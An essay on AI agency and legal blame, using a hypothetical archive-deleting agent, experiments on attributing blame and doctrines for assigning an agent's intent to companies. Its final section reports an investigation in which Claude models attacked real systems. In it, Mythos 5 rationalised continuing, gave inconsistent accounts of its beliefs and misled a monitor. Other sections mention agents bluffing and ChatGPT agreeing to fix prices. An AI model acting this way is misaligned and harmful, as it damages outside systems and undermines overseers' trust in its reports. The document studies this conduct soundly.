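The instance is the best match for the wrongdoer, because it had the evidence and made the choice. But it has probably stopped running by the time the customer complains. If the instance that answers the complaint apologises for "my mistake", it is taking the blame for something another instance did.

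The weights last longer, but the same weights may be doing an unrelated task elsewhere at the moment of the deletion. The persona is a poor candidate for blame because a developer can give new weights the old name. The product as a whole explains the deletion best, because the agent might have left the folder alone under different instructions or without permission to delete. But people at the developer and the hosting company chose those instructions and permissions, so blaming the product soon leads to blaming them.

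A company avoids this problem because the same organisation acts, receives the complaint and can reform. It has an entry in a public register, a board and accounts, and it cannot be quickly copied in large numbers. Mergers can complicate this, but the law has rules about which company inherits the old one's debts.

Ordinary people may not pay much attention to these distinctions. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people judge AIs in general for what a single one has done. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system as a language model plus an agentic tool, and participants judged the tool to be more of a cause than the model. This is a minor problem for anyone who wants to blame the model, which would normally do the reasoning.

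Engineers could reduce the problem by giving one long-running agent its own memory and keeping that agent separate from all others. Its deployer could also register it. These steps would make it easier to say who did what, though the memory might still be a file that the deployer could edit or copy into another agent.

### Whether people blame machines, and whom they let off

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether blaming machines lets people off, as Velasquez feared that blaming companies would.

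Stuart and Kneer compared a human, a company and a robot in the same scenario. "Jarvis" manages potato fields for a farming business and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with AI "which can make its own decisions". The story also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone fell ill. Each of the 513 American participants read one of the twelve versions and gave ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

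The kind of agent made almost no difference to how wrong people thought the action was, and a small difference to how much they blamed the agent (partial eta squared of 0.038). Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had a much larger effect, at 0.219. People blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less in most versions.

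The robot also received less blame when people fell ill than when rain washed the danger away. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a real disaster, people want to find a human who can answer for it. If so, blaming machines may do least to shield people from blame when the harm is serious. But the combined effect of agent and outcome was small (0.040), and the study did not test this explanation.

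Participants were also as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say that the human did. They could have put "knew" in scare quotes or said that the robot only "had information", but they did not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the story had stated that Jarvis knew.

The preprint and the published paper report the same data but frame them differently. In the preprint, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would blame the human most, the company less and the robot least. The result for the company did not match this prediction, and the published version leaves the prediction out. It instead frames the study around a "slippery slope", in which people start by treating a robot as having goals and end up believing it has a mind. Only the preprint lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally. Neither version reports the answers,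 which would have been the most useful ones for a debate about intent.

In a related experiment, Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) tested directly whether blame shifts from people to machines. The 347 participants read about a robot that used a fertiliser despite knowing of a 20% risk of pollution. The simplest version of the robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced version had those concepts and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions.

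People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two (effect size 0.131), and were far less inclined to think it knew about the risk (0.347). Giving a robot emotions made no significant difference, so these participants did not seem to share the philosophers' view that blame requires feeling.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that a more sophisticated robot takes some of the blame off the company that uses it, but the evidence is thin. The company's blame fell only slightly as the robots improved (0.017), and the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). People did think the company had acted less wrongly when it used a better robot (0.071). But that may be a reasonable judgement about how careful the company was, since it is more reckless to leave fertiliser decisions to a machine that has no concept of pollution.

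Other studies give clearer signs of a trade-off between blaming an AI and blaming humans. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and blamed the humans involved less. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, ran three studies with a total of 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, more blame for either one meant less for the other.

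Carro and Lagnado's scenario is closer to the archive case. In it, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI hacks into bank accounts. The researchers varied who chose the goal and who chose the means, with just over fifty participants for each version. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100. The effect size here is the average gap between the two ratings, divided by how much that gap varied from person to person.

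| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

The middle row matches the case of the deleted archive, where the employee wanted a working server and the agent picked the folder. Participants still gave the user about 50 points of blame for a harmless instruction. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants treated the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one, but their view of the AI's role did not change.

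### What people do and what they ought to do

The results of these experiments help predict what juries, customers and voters will do. They don't show whether a machine deserves blame, because people may be wrong about that, just as jurors may be wrong about a company's state of mind. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided".

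The trade-offs do not show that people deserve less blame when a machine deserves some. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. If two burglars plan a break-in together, each can deserve full blame. So if the hosting company was careless with its permissions, it deserves the same blame for that whether or not the agent deserves any. A machine's abilities can still affect what its user should have done, because relying on a competent system may be less careless than relying on a poor one.

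This answers the worry in principle, but people who think blame has to add up to a fixed total will still let someone off. The simplest precaution would be to tell them that the machine cannot be at fault, as American tort law already does. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 199 American mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% gave some to the AI. Then they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and had to divide the fault again among the other three.

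The AI's share of the blame often went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated it. That wide range leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but even the low figure is a problem for anyone who expects the company that could have prevented the accident to be blamed. Jurors in the archive case might decide that the customer should have kept a copy. The customer would then get less compensation in most American states, and none in the few where any fault bars a claim.

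Nguyen and colleagues suggest that anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI should be liable for all the damages the victim is entitled to, not just their own share. This would help a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because the court would subtract the victim's share first.

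## The view that the system's purposes count as its deployer's

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after the trip, and its staff refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where it argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

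The ruling held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer, but it did not involve a guilty mind. Moffatt only had to show that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so what the chatbot knew or wanted was irrelevant. Some lawyers would go further and count an AI system's knowledge and purposes, as well as its words, as those of the company that uses it. The system would not be a legal person or be to blame itself, but the hosting company in the deleted-archive example could be guilty of a crime because of what its agent knew.

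### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay give this approach a general theory. They separate an AI system's *status*, meaning whether it is a legal person with rights and duties, from *attribution*, meaning whom the law treats as acting and intending when the system acts. They would leave the status of AI systems as it is and let courts attribute the systems' conduct to people and companies. American contract law already does this. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract that no human has read.

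One objection is that this makes AI systems persons in all but name. Gervais and Nay reply that a legal person is a person across the whole of the law, whereas a court can attribute an AI system's conduct to a company in a contract case and decline to do so in a criminal one. The system gains no right to sue, own property or claim constitutional protection, and a human or a company always bears the consequences. They point out that the law has long treated animals similarly, by making owners pay for the harm that dangerous animals do. The comparison answers the objection about personhood, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to attribute purposes, because no court treats a dog's aim of biting someone as its owner's aim.

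Courts would weigh five factors in deciding when an AI system's conduct should count as intentional: how much initiative the system takes, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The agent that deleted the archive took the initiative, since nobody told it which folder to delete. It might also have tried another way to free the space if the deletion had failed. Customers rely on the hosting company more than on its agent, but looking after the only copy of someone's records is fairly risky.

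Only initiative and persistence bear on whether the agent had anything like an intention. The other factors are reasons to hold somebody responsible. A system's behavior is no more purposeful when its makers cannot explain it or when a hospital uses it. Gervais and Nay can accept this, since they think intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, but a finding of "intent" could then rest largely on policy. That is tolerable if the result is compensation, but harder to defend if it is a criminal conviction.

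Gervais and Nay are more cautious about criminal law. They reject the idea that a machine can have a guilty mind, and would look instead at the people who chose to deploy it. If the hosting company's managers knew that such agents sometimes delete the wrong files, and still gave this one unrestricted access to customers' data, they may have been reckless. If they deliberately avoided testing it, a court might find them wilfully blind. Gervais and Nay also suggest new offences of endangering people by deploying a poorly controlled system, which would apply even if no harm followed. Since this approach assigns guilt only to humans, there would be no guilty mind to attribute if the managers had been careful.

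### Software as an employee

Diamantis proposed that jurors should judge companies much as they judge people. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he warned that companies would increasingly escape liability as they moved work from employees to algorithms.

Existing rules work when employees deliberately use software to break the law. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021) describes sellers of posters on Amazon who agreed to fix prices and wrote programs to carry out the agreement. The executives had guilty minds, which *respondeat superior* could attribute to their companies. But when software causes harm even though every employee did their job properly, there is no guilty mind to attribute.

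Diamantis would treat what an algorithm does as a company's own act if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. Signs of control include designing, monitoring and modifying the algorithm, and being able to override it or switch it off. He thinks Uber met all of these conditions with the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, so Uber would count as having killed her. The case of Wanda Holbrook, whom a robot crushed to death at a car-parts plant in 2015, is harder. Her employer benefited from the robot, but did not seem to have designed it and may have had no power to modify it or shut it down. If it had no such power, Diamantis would look for another company that did.

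This proposal covers only acts. A prosecutor who had shown that Uber killed the pedestrian would still have to prove that the company had a culpable state of mind. Diamantis went further in *Employed Algorithms* (2022), which proposes what he calls a *labour model*. On this model, an algorithm that a company controls and benefits from is an "employed algorithm", and if it causes civil or criminal harm, the company should be liable just as if a human employee had caused it. This raises a difficulty for serious crimes, because a prosecutor would have to find something in the algorithm that could count as a state of mind.

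In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Brady raises the related objection that *respondeat superior* requires an intent to benefit the company, and an AI system pursues its programmed goals without that intent. Brady would instead treat AI as part of the corporate collective and combine its knowledge with that of the staff, as the court combined the knowledge of the tellers at the Bank of New England. Combining might work for knowledge but, as with human staff, not for aims. Brady is also discussing systems that a company builds for itself. The hosting company's agent runs on another company's model, so it is less obviously an extension of the hosting company.

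A current American case suggests that a deployer would also have a weak defence in saying that it never controlled an agent whose reasoning it could not inspect. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday, and in July 2024 a federal judge let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that its software took part in hiring decisions and did not just apply the employers' criteria mechanically. She also saw nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguished delegating such work to a program from delegating it to a person.

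In *Algorithm as Agent*, Cheng-chi Chang (2026) defends this theory. He argues that the employers keep control in the legal sense as long as they have the right to end the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule a rejection, even if they seldom do so. The hosting company had similar powers over its agent. But the same ruling dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern the software's unequal effects on different groups and do not require anyone to have meant to discriminate. The case therefore supports attributing software's actions, but not its intentions, to its deployer.

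Mukherjee and Chang would use a system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Under their proposal, *Operational Agency*, a court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as one for foresight, and its safety features as one for reasonable care. The court would then map how the developer, deployer, user and AI systems had influenced one another, and divide the blame among the people and companies. In the archive case, the map might show that the agent was trying to free disk space, that it had read the backup log, and that nobody had to approve deletions. The missing approval step is evidence about the hosting company, but it is harder to see how the agent's aim is evidence about the employee, who only wanted a working server.

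Mukherjee and Chang cite a precedent from Roman law. A slave was not a legal person, but could do business using a fund that his master had set aside. If the master had ordered a deal, he was liable for all of it. Otherwise he might owe no more than the fund was worth. The rule covered debts, not guilt, but it shows that the law can make a principal's liability depend on what he authorised.

### A machine that fixes prices

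In *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, Asil and Wollmann apply attribution to a crime that requires a guilty mind. In their example, the manager of firm A hands pricing over to a large language model that can send emails. Without the manager's knowledge, the model emails the manager of a competitor, firm B, offering to raise A's price by 20% if B does the same. B's manager agrees. Two humans who exchanged these messages could go to prison under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels.

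Price-fixing between competitors is always illegal, so the case depends on whether there was an agreement and whether there was criminal intent. To establish agreement, Asil and Wollmann rely on the principle that courts look for outward signs of assent and ignore private reservations. In July 2023 they told ChatGPT to act as a pricing program and, posing as a rival's manager, offered it the 20% deal. ChatGPT accepted, but in other sessions it replied that it had no authority to accept, or suggested negotiating without breaking antitrust law. One acceptance is enough to make an agreement, though these results don't show that ChatGPT would reliably collude.

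To prove intent, prosecutors need only show that a defendant knew the probable consequences of fixing prices. When Asil and Wollmann asked ChatGPT about collusion, it answered that collusion raises prices, harms consumers, and is illegal and unethical in most jurisdictions, so they conclude that the model had the necessary knowledge. They then use *respondeat superior* to attribute the crime to firm A, which had authorised the model to set prices and stood to profit. On their account, both firms and B's manager could be guilty, but A's manager would be guilty only if he had the necessary intent himself.

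The finding that A agreed with B is fairly secure. Under contract law, a program's message can commit the firm that uses it, so a court could make that finding without deciding whether the model had a mind.

The finding of intent is the step most open to challenge. A model that can describe the harm of collusion when asked has the relevant information, but it may not have used it when it sent the email. Experiments could help establish whether it did, but they could not show that the law should treat a model as capable of having a guilty mind.

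Asil and Wollmann offer three arguments that the system's purposes should count as its deployer's. First, a court upheld Hilton's conviction although no employee had been convicted. But a purchasing agent had still made the threat. Second, the Bank of New England was convicted on its employees' combined knowledge, but all of that knowledge belonged to people. Finally, they compare the model to a psychopath, who knows the rules without caring about them and whom the law still holds guilty. This shows that lacking a conscience doesn't excuse someone who is otherwise capable of crime, but it doesn't show that the model is capable of crime, since a satnav also lacks a conscience and can't commit one.

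Their comparison with contract law also works less well for intent. According to the official comments on the Electronic Transactions Act, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". That makes sense for an online shop, whose owner intends to sell things. But Firm A's manager intended to set profitable prices and may never have thought of joining a cartel.

### The archive under each doctrine

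Suppose it is a crime to destroy a customer's data knowing that no other copy exists. The agent read in the backup log that the folder was the only copy and deleted it anyway. Nobody at the hosting company knew about the folder or the log entry, and everyone there had taken reasonable care. The table shows whether the company would be guilty if only human minds counted, and if the law treated the agent as an employee who knew what it had read.

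| Doctrine | Only human minds count | The agent counts as an employee |
|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Directing mind (*Tesco*) | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| *Meridian* | Not guilty | Depends on the statute |
| Senior manager (section 250) | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Collective knowledge | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Australian corporate culture | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
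| Systems intentionality | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Diamantis's proposal for jurors | Probably not guilty | Arguable |

Whether the agent counts matters most under *respondeat superior* and collective knowledge, because without the agent there is no knowledge to attribute to the company. If the agent counts, a careful company would be convicted under either doctrine. Under *respondeat superior*, as the Hilton case shows, it would be convicted even if it had told the agent never to delete the only copy of anything.

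Treating the agent as an employee makes no difference under the English tests that require someone senior. An agent that looks after servers is far below board level, and section 250 applies only to individuals. *Meridian* is more promising for a prosecutor, because a judge might reason that a law protecting stored data would be useless if companies could avoid it by leaving all deletions to software.

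Under the Australian Code, even if the AI agent counted as an employee, the prosecution would have to show that the company's culture was at fault, which is unlikely if the company was careful. Under the theory of systems intentionality, one bad deletion in a well-run system is poor evidence that the company meant to destroy files. Under Diamantis's proposal, jurors who saw the company as a single actor might well say that it had read the log and knowingly deleted the folder.

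Attributing the agent's *purpose* to the company makes little difference, because the company would then have deleted the folder to free disk space, which is an innocent aim. The agent's *knowledge* is what could convict the company, so it matters how much counts as knowledge. According to Asil and Wollmann's summary of *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat information on a corporation's servers as known to the corporation. Without a strict limit, the hosting company would count as knowing everything in millions of log files that nobody had opened. It would be more reasonable to count only what the agent had read and could have acted on.

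### A company with no human managers

According to Gervais and Nay, several American states already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Suppose the hosting company's founder puts an AI agent in charge of every decision, then retires and lives on the profits. The managing agent starts other agents to look after the servers, and one of them deletes the archive.

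The company is a legal person, so the customer can sue it and a prosecutor can charge it. But nothing in the company except the AI agent managing it could know or intend anything. A court that attributed the AI's state of mind to the company would in effect be convicting the AI under the company's name. If an AI system cannot have a guilty mind, this is no better than convicting the system itself.

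Diamantis's control test also gives a strange result. It asks whether a company can monitor, change or switch off an algorithm, but this company could do so only through the algorithm that runs it. A court could look to the founder instead. On Gervais and Nay's approach, the founder may have been reckless to leave the agent unsupervised. But if the founder had taken good advice and added sensible safeguards, the company might be guilty even though no human deserved blame.

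*AI Accountability from the Outside In* raises the possibility that AI will eventually push the law towards "fully depersonalized" corporate accountability, in which managers' personal fault hardly matters. That could work for compensation, especially if the company had to carry insurance, but it is much less convincing as an account of blame. The best case for blaming companies relied on members who could understand a complaint and reform the organisation, and this company has none. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring every company to have a human with the power to stop its agents and a duty to supervise them, much like Abbott and Sarch's "Responsible Person".

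### Whether this is strict liability under another name

If a company can be guilty because of what its agent knew, even though everyone there was careful, why should the law require a guilty mind at all? Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, openly proposes strict liability for users where the risks are commonly known, with separate offences, based on intent, for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. He thinks AI agents cannot have criminal intent, and he worries that they will hire people online to carry out parts of a crime without telling them what the work is for. A user convicted under the strict rule would at least not be falsely labelled as having meant harm.

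Attribution differs slightly from strict liability. Under strict liability, the hosting company would be guilty whenever its agent destroyed an only copy, whereas attribution would clear the company if the log had wrongly listed a backup, because the agent would not have known it was destroying the only copy. But the company's own care would make no difference under attribution, so for the company it is still liability without fault.

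Defenders reply that control and benefit justify attributing the system's purposes to the deployer. The hosting company decides which files the agent can access, and can watch it or shut it down, so liability gives the company a reason to use those powers well. The company also keeps the money it saves by not employing a technician, so it seems fair that it should bear the losses too. Diamantis adds that current law encourages companies to automate hastily, because they are safe from liability when no employee is culpable.

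These are good reasons to make the company pay, but weaker reasons to convict it of *knowingly* destroying data, because it would have had the same control and benefit if the deletion had been a freak accident. When a human employee knowingly destroys data, the employee's guilt explains why the act is worse than an accident. Defenders of this view could say the same about an AI agent only if they held that the agent itself was culpable, which Gervais and Nay, for example, deny.

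Control is also often divided between companies. The hosting company can restrict what the agent may do, but only the developer can retrain the model. Diamantis acknowledges that several companies may control the same algorithm in different ways, and that courts would have to draw uncertain lines between them. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he set out criteria for any scheme that makes companies responsible for algorithms, and concluded that most available schemes fail to meet them.

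His 2021 proposal is less open than the labour model to the objection that it imposes strict liability. The deletion would count as the hosting company's act, but a prosecutor would have to prove the company's fault separately, perhaps by showing that it had ignored earlier near misses or dropped an approval step to save money. A careful company would be innocent, and the customer would have to seek compensation in a civil court. Some knowing deletions by agents would then lead to no conviction, which seems acceptable because a company that took proper care has not shown the disregard for its customers that a crime of knowledge is meant to condemn.

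## Whether current models act with intent

A court could use attribution to convict the hosting company of knowingly destroying the archive only if the agent knew that it was deleting the only copy. Saying that the agent deleted the folder *in order to* free disk space also assumes that it was pursuing a goal. Neither assumption is obviously true of a program that works by producing text. Researchers can partly test both by changing an agent's circumstances and watching what it does.

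### When an outcome counts as intended

Some computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define it slightly differently, saying that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were the same outcome guaranteed. In their example, Alice waters her plants and gets her shoes wet. She intends the plants to grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Wet shoes are only a side effect, since she would still water the plants if her shoes were certain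 to get wet regardless.

Both definitions assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU). Utility is a number for how much the agent values a result, and expected utility averages over the possible results according to how likely the agent thinks each one is. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, an agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set *O* that meets two conditions:

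1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′* with *O* held at the values *a* would give it), for at least one alternative action *a′* from a chosen list.
2. No smaller set within *O* meets condition 1.

The agent intends a particular result, such as a free disk rather than a full one, if it also thinks that result is possible and likes it at least as much as any other it thinks possible.

Suppose the agent in the deleted-archive example values a running server at 10, the loss of the customer's records at −2 and the trouble of deleting a folder at −1. The agent is certain that deleting the folder will free the space needed to get the server running and will also destroy the records. Deleting the folder is worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, and the only alternative is to leave it alone.

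| What we guarantee if the agent leaves the folder alone | Value of leaving it alone | At least as good as deleting (7)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The space is free | 10 | Yes |
| The records are lost | −2 | No |
| The space is free and the records are lost | 8 | Yes |

The agent intends to free the space, because it would have no reason to delete the folder if the space were already free. The loss is a foreseen side effect, not an intended outcome, because the agent would still have its reason to delete the folder if the loss were guaranteed anyway. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also stop the agent from deleting the folder, but guaranteeing the free space is enough by itself, so condition 2 rules out counting the pair as intended.

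If the agent had a grudge and valued the loss at +5, deleting the folder would be worth 14. Leaving it alone would be worth 10 if the space were guaranteed anyway, 5 if the loss were, and 15 if both were. The agent would leave the folder alone only in the last case, so it would intend both outcomes, like a technician who wants to fix the server and hurt the customer.

This kind of intention corresponds to purpose in the Model Penal Code, but not to knowledge, because Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out side effects that the agent is almost sure will happen. Their definition also doesn't distinguish an agent that regrets the loss from one that doesn't care about it, although we blame people in large part for how little they care about others.

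Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. If no option is more burdensome than another, an agent is blameworthy for an outcome to the degree that, by its own estimate, its action made the outcome more likely than the best alternative would have. An agent that deleted data when it was certain no other copy existed would score 1, the maximum, even if it did not intend the loss. If it thought there was a one in five chance that no other copy existed, it would score 0.2. We can also use the probability the agent *should* have believed, so that a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug can still be blamed for the harm it does. But the formula would give a score to any system with beliefs and preferences, so it assumes that the system is fit to be blamed and can't show that it is.

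The answer also depends on how we describe the situation. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can save five people by diverting a trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If we treat the collision and the man's death as separate outcomes, the bystander intends only the collision. If we treat them as one, he intends the death. Similarly, if we treat destroying the records and freeing the space as one event, guaranteeing that event makes leaving the folder alone worth 8, so the agent intends to destroy the records. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would combine the outcomes only if the agent could not imagine one without the other. An agent that can read a backup log can presumably represent a folder that has a backup, so it seems fairer to treat the outcomes as separate, but a prosecutor might disagree, and the mathematics would not settle the argument.

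These utilities are invented, and nobody can read a model's utilities directly from its weights. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the test, in which we fix an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that this version matches the original definition if the agent always maximises its expected utility and changes course only when it gains from the change. In the archive case, we could free the space before the agent starts and see whether it still deletes the folder. We could then fill the disk again, tell the agent that the records are already unreadable, and see whether it still deletes them.

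Ward and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. The researchers also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

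In another case where the test went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. Changing a prompt can do more than guarantee one outcome, so a single change in behaviour is weak evidence of intent.

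### Whether persistence shows intention

Courts often infer purpose from persistence. Someone who finds a door locked and tries the window probably wanted to get in. Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents persist in this way. They asked an agent to build a small web server with a login system and sabotaged its work with missing software, files it could not open, network conflicts and corrupted settings. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures.

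The agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, and often mentioned earlier failures when it changed its plan. It sometimes gave up, but when it did, it explained what was blocking it. It did not switch to a different goal in any of the 50 trials. Oddly, it succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once. Gervais and Nay think this forced it to drop its first approach, for example by changing programming language, whereas milder failures only led it to adjust that approach.

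In their other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to keep costs down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. The agents reached agreement every time, usually in less than half the available rounds. They also bluffed without being told to, inventing budget limits and costs.

The server experiment may show only competence. Getting round missing software is part of building a server, so any program that is good at the job will do it. A better test would change the goal rather than the obstacles, for example by having a working server appear halfway through. An agent that was trying to get a server running should then stop, while one that was just going through familiar steps would continue. Gervais and Nay did not try this. They also gave the agent no attractive alternative, so it is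 not very surprising that it never switched.

But competence and intention may be closer than this suggests, because flexible competence at reaching a goal already involves most of what makes up a functional intention. The experiment is decent evidence that the agent had a functional intention to build the server, but much weaker evidence about how an agent treats harm it causes on the way, which is what matters in the archive case. The bluffing comes closer, but people often bluff about budgets, and a model trained on human writing might reproduce the habit without any plan to mislead.

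The experiments themselves also warrant some caution, because Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran them and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering.

### What Claude models took to be real

More detailed evidence comes from four incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's machines. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore reported that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". This is right about how the models got online, but it leaves open what they thought they were doing once connected.

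In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explained that the models had mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It called this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September, after a longer investigation that also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by continuing with the task even when this could do harm.

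The investigators used four methods. They read the models' written reasoning. They paused copies of a run at chosen points and questioned the model. They edited the record of a run, restarted the model from that point many times, and counted how often it did the same thing. Finally, they used tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words.

Each method has weaknesses. Models do not write down everything that affects them, their answers changed with the wording of the questions, and the translation tools can produce false details. A restarted run may continue bad behaviour already in the record. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to grade the results and could not check all the grading by hand.

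#### Mythos 5

In the most serious incident, a model called Mythos 5 put a harmful program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model noticed signs that it was on the real internet. It wrote that publishing the program there would be a real attack and not okay, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. From then on, it explained away evidence that the internet was real. When outside systems installed the program, for example, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

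To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, the investigators showed each result from the run in isolation to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances classified 79% of the results as real. During the run itself, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases (about 1%), described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the other 27%.

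This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The separate instances had to answer a question that the original could ignore. They also saw each result without the original's instructions, which said that there was no internet access. Those instructions made it reasonable for the original to discount some evidence that it was affecting real systems, but less so as the evidence grew. Mythos 5 instead became less likely to acknowledge the possibility. Soon after it settled on its plan, it admitted in up to about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems, but it admitted this in almost none when it published the program.

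The investigators then edited the record to make the internet look more clearly real or more clearly simulated. When they restarted the model from just before it committed to publishing, evidence that the system was real raised the share of restarts in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time whichever evidence it saw. At an earlier point, before it had done any harm, the added evidence made no clear difference to its behaviour either.

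The model's conduct did change when the investigators added a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica. In these restarts it never took its original route to publishing, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. A reminder of which systems were part of the exercise also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of restarts if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if three more steps came in between.

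The model's admissions depended partly on who it was told would read its answers. Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the investigators described a question as a private note that the operators would not see. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was carrying on, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. At least some of these answers cannot have been honest reports of what it believed, though Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

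Tools for reading internal activity weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not state. The model referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, but for 44 of them (19%) the tools described the surroundings as real. The tools also found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic does not treat either result as decisive. The model was writing out a case for carrying on, so a tool output such as "building a justification" may only describe that text.

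A model's written reasoning can be misleading. One of Anthropic's monitors is an AI model that reads the record of a run and flags dangerous actions. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the written reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A prosecutor who took a model's written reasoning as evidence of its intent could be misled in the same way.

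#### The other models

An unreleased research model did more to find out where it was. It ran tests and produced about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, but concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Separate instances judged 66% of its evidence to be real, compared with the 31% it judged real in its own reasoning.

The model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign. But when the investigators restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped if they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. In another experiment, they gave it a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and it always used the command within four steps of losing its original target.

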